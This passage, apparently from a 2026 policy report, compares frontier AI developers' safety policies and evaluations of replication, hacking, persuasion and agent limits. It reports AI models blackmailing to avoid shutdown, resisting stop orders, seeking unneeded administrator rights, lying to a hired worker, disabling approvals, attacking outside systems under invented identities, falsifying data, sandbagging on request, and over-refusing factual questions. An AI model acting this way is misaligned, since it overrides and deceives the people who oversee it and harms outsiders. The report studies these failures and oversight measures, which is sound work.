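Competition clearly contributed, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as its main reason. SoftBank set a written condition in the earlier OpenAI case, but no funder is known to have asked for this change. Anthropic described the downside of pausing as lost influence over safety, not lost revenue. Outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting its influence or its revenue, because a developer that fell behind would lose both.

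Even if some safeguards are not yet possible, competition is still part of the reason developers go ahead without them. A developer has to choose between going ahead and giving up its position only if it expects others to overtake it; otherwise, it could wait until the safeguards became possible.

Anthropic also gave up the commitment before keeping it had required any sacrifice. One test of attention set out at the start of this report was whether a developer sets a limit before seeing the results. Anthropic did so in 2023, then changed the rule as its models came closer to the limit. Competition seems to have removed the company's obligation to pause more than its willingness. Anthropic later held back Mythos and postponed a training run, and under version 3.1 it may pause whenever it thinks best.

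### When Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for a doubled rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, in which it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold counts both progress Anthropic has seen and progress it expects.

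Anthropic may have been late to recognise that its models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so.

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to stop only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have all made strong safety arguments. At this stage, it plans to do ambitious security research, have other AI systems search logs of all critical AI development for trouble, test Claude's alignment, and get outside review of its Risk Reports. It has made some progress on its roadmap. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it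 completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. Neither achievement limits what an agent can access.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering a stricter policy to keep people in control of designing and building new frontier models. The company does not expect to be able to let Claude do this work safely without meaningful human oversight.

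The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a direct say in the decision, which its voting rights do not. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

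### How OpenAI treats replication and persuasion

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework split up its single "model autonomy" category. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while autonomous replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold or requiring a particular safeguard. The framework defines replication broadly, as the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Few definitions in any developer's policy come closer to describing unauthorised reach. The only response the framework lists is to convert replication into a category with thresholds.

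OpenAI's reason was that it did not yet understand well enough how replication would lead to harm. It sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe danger is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

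Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to both changes. He thinks a developer that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially when the danger is replication. He had also considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best parts of the first framework, because other similar policies lacked it.

Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The old category would probably not have prevented this, since it covered whether a model could change people's beliefs, not whether it flattered them. But the episode exposes a gap in any policy built around mass casualties, because a model can influence very many people in small ways without approaching the threshold.

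Both subjects have returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its highest tier for loss of control includes models that can acquire resources and expand their capacity while people are trying to stop them. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It has set no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks developers can often handle better by monitoring models after release.

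### OpenAI's Critical threshold in practice

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical level, which is supposed to trigger a halt. The evidence about Astra's hacking abilities came in August 2026, before any such update.

OpenAI carried out a partial halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many other tasks until it could move them to more secure systems. Some work on Astra continued under the new requirements. The response disrupted OpenAI's work and was broadly what the framework intended. But OpenAI worked out the requirements during the episode, so it was also deciding what would satisfy its own rule.

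OpenAI said in August that it would revise its 2025 framework. No revised version is publicly known, but the company has described its new practices in a series of posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and adds that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These practices are stricter than the 2025 framework, but OpenAI could relax them more quietly than it could rewrite a formal policy.

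OpenAI's framework also says that if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition makes this clause stricter than the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy, though a company could meet it by doing little if the other developer were very careless.

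OpenAI's preferred solution is the shared thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed in November. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants common standards partly so that careful developers don't suffer for their caution. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company measures perplexity on its own private code.

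### How the policies compare

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon come from METR's December 2025 comparison, so they may not reflect later policy revisions. "Not listed" means METR does not name the subject among the dangers the policy covers.

| Developer | Replication | Gaining resources | Self-improvement | Persuasion | When it must stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
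| Anthropic (July 2026) | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold | No threshold | Only if clearly ahead, or if competitors have strong safeguards | Chief executive and scaling officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
| OpenAI (both frameworks) | Research category | In the top tier for loss of control | Thresholds | Named, but without tiers | Release at High and development at Critical, if safeguards are inadequate | Management; the foundation's committee can halt a release |
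| Google DeepMind | Not listed; covers misalignment | Not listed; covers misalignment | Threshold | Covers harmful manipulation | Sets conditions for halting release and development | Management |
| Meta | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Sets conditions for halting release and development | Management |
| xAI | Not listed; covers loss of control | Not listed; covers loss of control | Not listed | Not listed | Sets conditions for halting release | Management |
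| Microsoft | Not listed; covers advanced autonomy | Not listed; covers advanced autonomy | Covered under advanced autonomy | Not listed | Sets conditions for halting release and development | Management |
| Amazon | Not listed | Not listed | Covers automated AI research | Not listed | Sets conditions for halting release | Management |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu AI | No policy among METR's twelve | – | – | – | – | – |

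The policies cover self-improvement better than any other form of reach, which makes sense because a developer can observe it in its own offices. Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a Meta model that copied itself or manipulated people would not meet any threshold unless it also helped with one of those. Of the five developers whose entries come from METR, only Google DeepMind lists manipulation as a danger in its policy.

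At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety policies. Chinese developers may have internal rules, but outsiders can't hold a company to unpublished rules.

"Must" also overstates how binding these policies are. A company can usually rewrite its own rule, as Anthropic did, although the law may now require it to follow the current version.

### The reach that no policy limits

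None of these policies is known to cap the total access or money that customers give to a developer's agents. In the earlier example, the manufacturer raised its purchasing agent's card limit to $50,000 a month, and ten thousand firms came to use the same model. If every firm set that limit, the agents could spend a total of $500 million a month. If a flaw made them waste all of it in one month, the loss would be half of what counts as severe in OpenAI's governance framework, and far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework.

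The manufacturer's decision would not prompt a review either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to major new features and other significant changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they might take the model past a threshold. But a customer who raises a spending limit doesn't change the model's capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings does depend on access, but it requires a plausible route to global catastrophe, and access to a stockroom doesn't provide one.

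The policies leave similar gaps for the other forms of reach. A policy may cover a model that copies itself without permission, but none of the published thresholds described here limits how many copies a developer runs for paying customers. The manipulation categories cover harmful influence but not how many people take a model's advice. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is based on the pace of progress and whether models could replace the company's staff, so it doesn't limit the share of research that Claude may lead.

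The developers have given reasons for keeping their policies narrow. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's policy covers a danger only if it is new, and companies were losing money to bad purchasing decisions long before AI. These are fair reasons for leaving a single customer's spending limit out of a policy about catastrophe, but weaker reasons for leaving out the combined spending limits of all customers, because no customer can see that total.

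When developers restrict what AI systems can access, they mostly restrict the systems they run themselves. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. Anthropic has counted its internal research and engineering agents, which numbered about 30,000 in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). Counting customers' agents would be harder, because customers hold much of the information about what their agents can access. A developer could start with the permissions that customers grant through its own products.

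## How developers test whether systems could or would expand their reach

A developer could count permissions to see how much reach its customers have granted an agent, but it has to run tests to find out whether the agent could take more, or would do so unprompted. Capability tests came first, because a system that cannot open an account or copy itself does not need to be monitored for doing either.

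### Replication, one step at a time

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, check whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves to new machines. The center found that they could not. In one exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and with a researcher's help it contacted a worker through the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. This lie, which people still cite, is weak evidence about replication because a system acting alone would not have a researcher's help.

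A test of the whole task gives little warning, since every model can fail it until one succeeds. Evaluators therefore break replication into steps. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four steps:

- Getting resources, which includes earning money, passing identity checks and renting computing power.
- Getting hold of the model's weights, the file of numbers that a copy needs in order to run.
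- Installing a working copy on a new machine.
- Persisting, so that the copy keeps running when people try to remove it or a server fails.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five models AISI tested. Given ten attempts at a task, it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and build lasting deployments. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on such tasks at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

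A model with a 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating. If it completed each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, and success at one didn't affect the others, it would complete all four in 13 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent a step, it would complete all four in 66 per cent of attempts. Moderate progress on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in how often a model replicates.

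Tests that skip steps can also make replication look easier than it is. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an open-weight model from Meta had copied itself in five of ten trials and one from Alibaba in nine of ten. The weights were already on the machine, so the models didn't have to steal them, pay for a server or pass an identity check.

Newer results mostly cover single steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to confine its models. Astra broke through ten, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one. Other layers of protection surround this software, so breaking through it would not have freed the model. The card assesses dangerous capabilities in the three areas where OpenAI's policy sets thresholds (biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement). It gives no overall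 result for replication.

### Breaking into networks

An agent that can break into other people's computers has less need to rent its own. AISI measures this ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

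AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. On 1 December the institute announced that two models had gained control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the purchasing agent's original $5,000 card would pay for 29 such runs a month.

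The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company would be. A setup error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind another barrier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of Windows' protections didn't work in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

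A model's performance also depends on how much computing power the tester allows it. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the security firm Irregular tested it on real software and hardware and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the more difficult group. When OpenAI's own experts let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents for many hours, it broke into the current release of a widely used browser. A negative result therefore applies only to the amount of computing power the tester allowed, and an attacker may use more.

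These abilities will spread beyond the companies that test for them. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards, and AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Haigh expects open models to match Astra at hacking during 2027.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and several AI models. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The table shows how much further the AI systems moved opinion than each group of human persuaders did.

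| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average. The last experiment measured money raised for Save the Children instead of opinions, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

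The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A developer that wanted to limit its agents' influence could therefore start by restricting the length and speed of their messages, although an agent as persuasive as a coached debater could still influence many people at once.

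This is evidence only of capability, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and, except in the donation experiment, gave up nothing by changing their minds. By contrast, a supplier's clerk who is persuaded to waive a deposit might have to explain the decision to a manager.

### SysAdmin

Propensity is harder to measure, because the tester has to provide an opportunity to misbehave without suggesting it. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Each model got ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read certain files. A model that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would be seeking power, because the task did not require them.

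The researchers gave seven models instructions that included one of two warnings, both or neither. One warning was that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests that checked its work. The other was that people would review its methods for shortcuts. Each model attempted ten tasks ten times under each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, read the records and flagged 51 tasks. Two human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, and the researchers adjusted the rates for the false alarms. The table also shows separate scores for how often models cheated on the tests and how strongly they resisted an order to stop work. Both scores run from 0 (never) to 1 (fully, every time).

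| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Cheating on tests | Resisting a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.03 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.01 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate probably reflects confusion more than deliberate attempts to gain access. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it often guessed what they involved and started on them. One explanation for Grok 4 Fast's clean record is that it tended to give up on hard tasks before the point where other models misbehaved. Across all the models, the judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. This pattern is worrying because customers are giving agents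 longer tasks, though Gemini's confusion may account for part of it.

The threat of termination had no clear effect on power-seeking. The judge flagged 2 per cent of tasks with neither warning, 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2.14 per cent with both. Claude Opus 4.6, however, responded to the threat by going back to fix earlier failures until its score passed 70 per cent. The judge counted this as self-preservation, but the model announced what it was doing, and many employers would welcome such behaviour.

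The stop orders, which matter more, each arrived as a security alert with a code that the model had already seen in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of them as probable tricks, reasoning that an attacker could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 asked for better proof. If the researchers had counted these refusals as power-seeking, which their definition would allow, Claude's rate would have been far above 1 per cent. But the suspicion is not unreasonable, because developers train models to distrust messages that impersonate their owners, and here a genuine order looked much like a forged one. Agents need to receive stop orders through a channel they can tell apart from everything else they read.

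SysAdmin's low rates are less certain than they look, mainly because of how the researchers checked for missed cases. They reviewed 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed, then an unstated number more, found nothing, and assumed that all 2,749 were clean. Fifty-one clean results alone would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 6 per cent, or about 160 tasks, four times as many as the study found. The judge was also one of the models under test, and the researchers had told it to treat some unneeded administrator rights as standard practice and ignore them. The judge did flag every run in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but blatant cases are the easiest to catch. Google Research paid for part of the work. All seven models tested are now well behind the frontier.

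### Self-preservation and the exchange of tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of staged experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email reads messages showing that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case in real use.

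In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some safeguards switched off. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model it studied from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its operator to stay in service when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive in a test scenario. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

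The exchange had an advantage over ordinary testing, because a competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults. But both companies were already selling the models, so the results came too late to delay a launch.

Later models do much better in these scenarios. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail. But the model also remarked unusually often that it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test.

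### GPT-6 Astra's release tests

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports an unusually broad set of propensity tests, several of them new. OpenAI ran most of them without the safeguards that customers' systems would have, and chose situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, so it occurred much more often than ordinary users would see.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
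| Tried to get past a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server while stuck on a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction in office software | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Followed improper instructions that other agents had apparently left | 52% | 0% |

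The tests of unauthorised transactions most closely resemble the case of the purchasing agent with a credit account. Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than its predecessor. But just telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut its rate of such transactions by four-fifths, so a customer's instructions can reduce them nearly as much as a new model can.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents. Each model redid the last step while another AI system imitated the tools. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063 per cent) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135 per cent). In one of the 34, a user wanted a helper agent that would run every hour to repair failing code. Astra set one up but, without being asked, enabled every action available to it and turned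 off the approvals, which gave the helper more reach than the job required. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI, an outside evaluator, reported in September that Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to target unrelated open-source projects during a simulated hacking exercise. Internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake in the exercise. Astra targeted such projects in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to win their maintainers' trust. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it targeted them in two of 500 runs.

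Both findings can be right. In OpenAI's test, the off-limits servers were part of the exercise, whereas AISI's scenario offered an apparently open internet. Astra may have learned restraint only in situations that resemble its training. An explicit prohibition helped a great deal in AISI's test, so a customer who assumes that an agent will infer one is taking a risk.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence in either direction, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

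### What the developers publish, and whether it changes a release

No other developer's published tests match OpenAI's exactly, so the comparison below shows what each developer's tests cover and does not rank the developers. The documents from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025 and describe models that those companies have since replaced.

| Developer | Tests bearing on reach | Result | Known effect on release |
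|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hacking, self-improvement, respecting limits, contact between agents | "Critical" at hacking, below "High" at self-improvement | Stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos models (2026) | Hacking and automated research, among others | Found unknown flaws in major systems; research threshold judged not met in November | Limited the first version to selected partners |
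| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Evading oversight and understanding its own situation | No concerning level | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Cyberattacks | No catastrophic ability | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Dishonesty and sycophancy, among others | Lied in 43 per cent of cases on one test | None |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that also covers Chinese developers. Its July 2025 edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Zhipu AI, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. These grades also cover governance and information sharing, so they are only a rough guide to testing.

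The clearest cases in which a test changed a release involve hacking. OpenAI had imposed restrictions inside the company in August, and it also trained Astra to refuse more requests before releasing it on 3 September. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes Astra more restrictive for accounts it considers risky. It also began monitoring Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools.

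Propensity tests have had less visible effects, with at least one exception. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and said it had largely fixed the problem.

The difference may arise because policies such as OpenAI's attach consequences to capabilities. OpenAI's card does not give a rate of unauthorised transactions that would have stopped Astra's release, although the company now requires models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them. OpenAI also promises not to let its models become harder to monitor "beyond a limit", but doesn't specify the limit. In 2025, xAI did publish a numerical limit, saying it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a standard test. A limit that lenient would rarely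 stop a release, but outsiders could at least see whether xAI kept to it.

### Contrived scenarios

Critics of these experiments argue that the behaviour of a model with few options in a melodramatic scenario about an affair reveals little about how a model would behave while filing invoices. They have a point about the rates. A blackmail rate of 96 per cent describes how the models reacted to that particular scenario, and AISI's exercise shows that one sentence of instruction can change a result substantially.

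Models also misbehave in tests not designed to provoke misbehaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which it had built to measure skill. Shortly afterwards AISI documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during testing that month, amid a series of cases in which models attacked real outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

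A more serious weakness is that the most realistic tests tend to follow accidents. OpenAI built its test with the off-limits server after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI based its exercise on attacks that models had already made. Such tests are good at showing whether a developer has fixed a known fault, but are much less likely to reveal a new one. Replaying ordinary work, as OpenAI did, is a promising alternative because it doesn't depend on the tester's imagination, but it can find only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

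### Models that recognise tests

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was being tested. That gap supports Anthropic's warning to investors about models that recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the figure was 9.6 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent in the original work.

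OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's better record. It excluded every replayed task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious incidents. This is useful evidence, but it covers only suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI found that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did and has more control over what it writes.

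Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether its exercise was a simulation, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. The result would be less alarming if Astra attacked outsiders only because it had correctly concluded that they were fictional. However, models from other developers have wrongly concluded that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted against real targets.

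Making tests more realistic is difficult, partly because the agents investigate their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which the open-source agent OpenClaw, confined to a sandbox, worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite AISI's precautions.

Capability tests have a related problem, because a model might deliberately do badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being noticed, the model usually succeeded, and the company admitted that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like, according to Transformer, an AI policy publication. If that were true, OpenAI's finding that Astra falls short of the High threshold for self-improvement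 would be less reassuring.

### Developers that grade themselves

OpenAI chose and ran most of the tests in its card, used its own models to judge many of the results, and decided what to emphasise. Six days after the release, it revised the alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Readers who relied on the first version, while customers were deciding whether to adopt the model, would have missed that emphasis.

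Outside testing reduces the problem but does not remove it. Apollo had three days, and AISI ran out of time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Both depended on OpenAI for access before the release. OpenAI deserves credit for printing AISI's unfavourable result in its own card, beside the claim that the model was better aligned. It could have left the result out, and readers would then have waited more than three weeks for AISI to publish it.

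### Many agents at once

Most of these tests examine one agent alone, but customers increasingly run several together. OpenAI has begun to test how agents respond to strangers. It gave each model a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs. Astra did so in 27 per cent and never followed the requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements do not cover contact between agents working for the same user, although it had already noticed such contact internally.

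Testing one agent at a time also hides the effect of scale. The purchasing agents in the earlier example place 16 orders a day for each of ten thousand customers. If they misbehaved seriously at the same rate as Astra did in the replayed coding tasks, 0.063 per cent, they would cause about 100 serious incidents every day. The rate for purchasing may differ from the rate for coding, so the true number could be much higher or lower. A developer could estimate it by measuring the rate on real orders and multiplying by the total number of orders, which it can work out roughly from its billing records.

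## Limits on agents in use, and the failures of 2026

Serious misbehaviour in one order in 1,600 would do much less harm if something stopped the agent before any money left the account. Developers and customers have five main ways to restrict a working agent, and the customer can loosen most of them.

| Limit | What it means for the purchasing agent | Who can usually loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can log in to suppliers' sites but not to the payroll system | The customer |
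| Isolated environment | It runs on a sealed-off computer, so a bad command can't damage other machines | Whoever runs the computer |
| Spending limit | Its card stops working at $5,000 a month | The customer |
| Human approval | It asks an employee before placing an order | The customer |
| Automated review | Another AI system reads its actions, and blocks or reports bad ones | Mostly the developer |

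Some of these limits are defaults that the user can turn off, such as Claude Code's approval prompts. A developer's automated checks run on its servers, so a customer generally can't remove them except by switching to an open-weight model. The customer chooses the spending limits and logins.

These limits can make a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model breaks into computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But a company that builds a product on a developer's model often writes its own instructions and harness, so it may not get the same protection.

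Human approval is under the most commercial pressure because it is slow. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic studied its own workforce and found that its agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to reply. By August its agents were working six hours for every hour its people worked. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

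Automated review costs much less than human review. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research systems adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they use to run models. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic's real-time filters. At that rate, checking one of the purchasing agent's $3 orders would cost about 60 cents, compared with $13.33 for an employee to read every step in the earlier example. The agent also keeps working during most automated review, so the developer keeps revenue it would lose if the agent had to stop for approval. Developers therefore have good reason to favour automated review over the other limits, even when it catches less than a person would.

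Review can also weaken over time without anyone deciding that it should. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit. People who check an agent's code tend to accept the agent's explanation of it. Staff grant exceptions to permissions one at a time, and drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The researchers also found that public documents name a role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit ends, but no role that can withdraw it.

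### What Anthropic's monitors blocked

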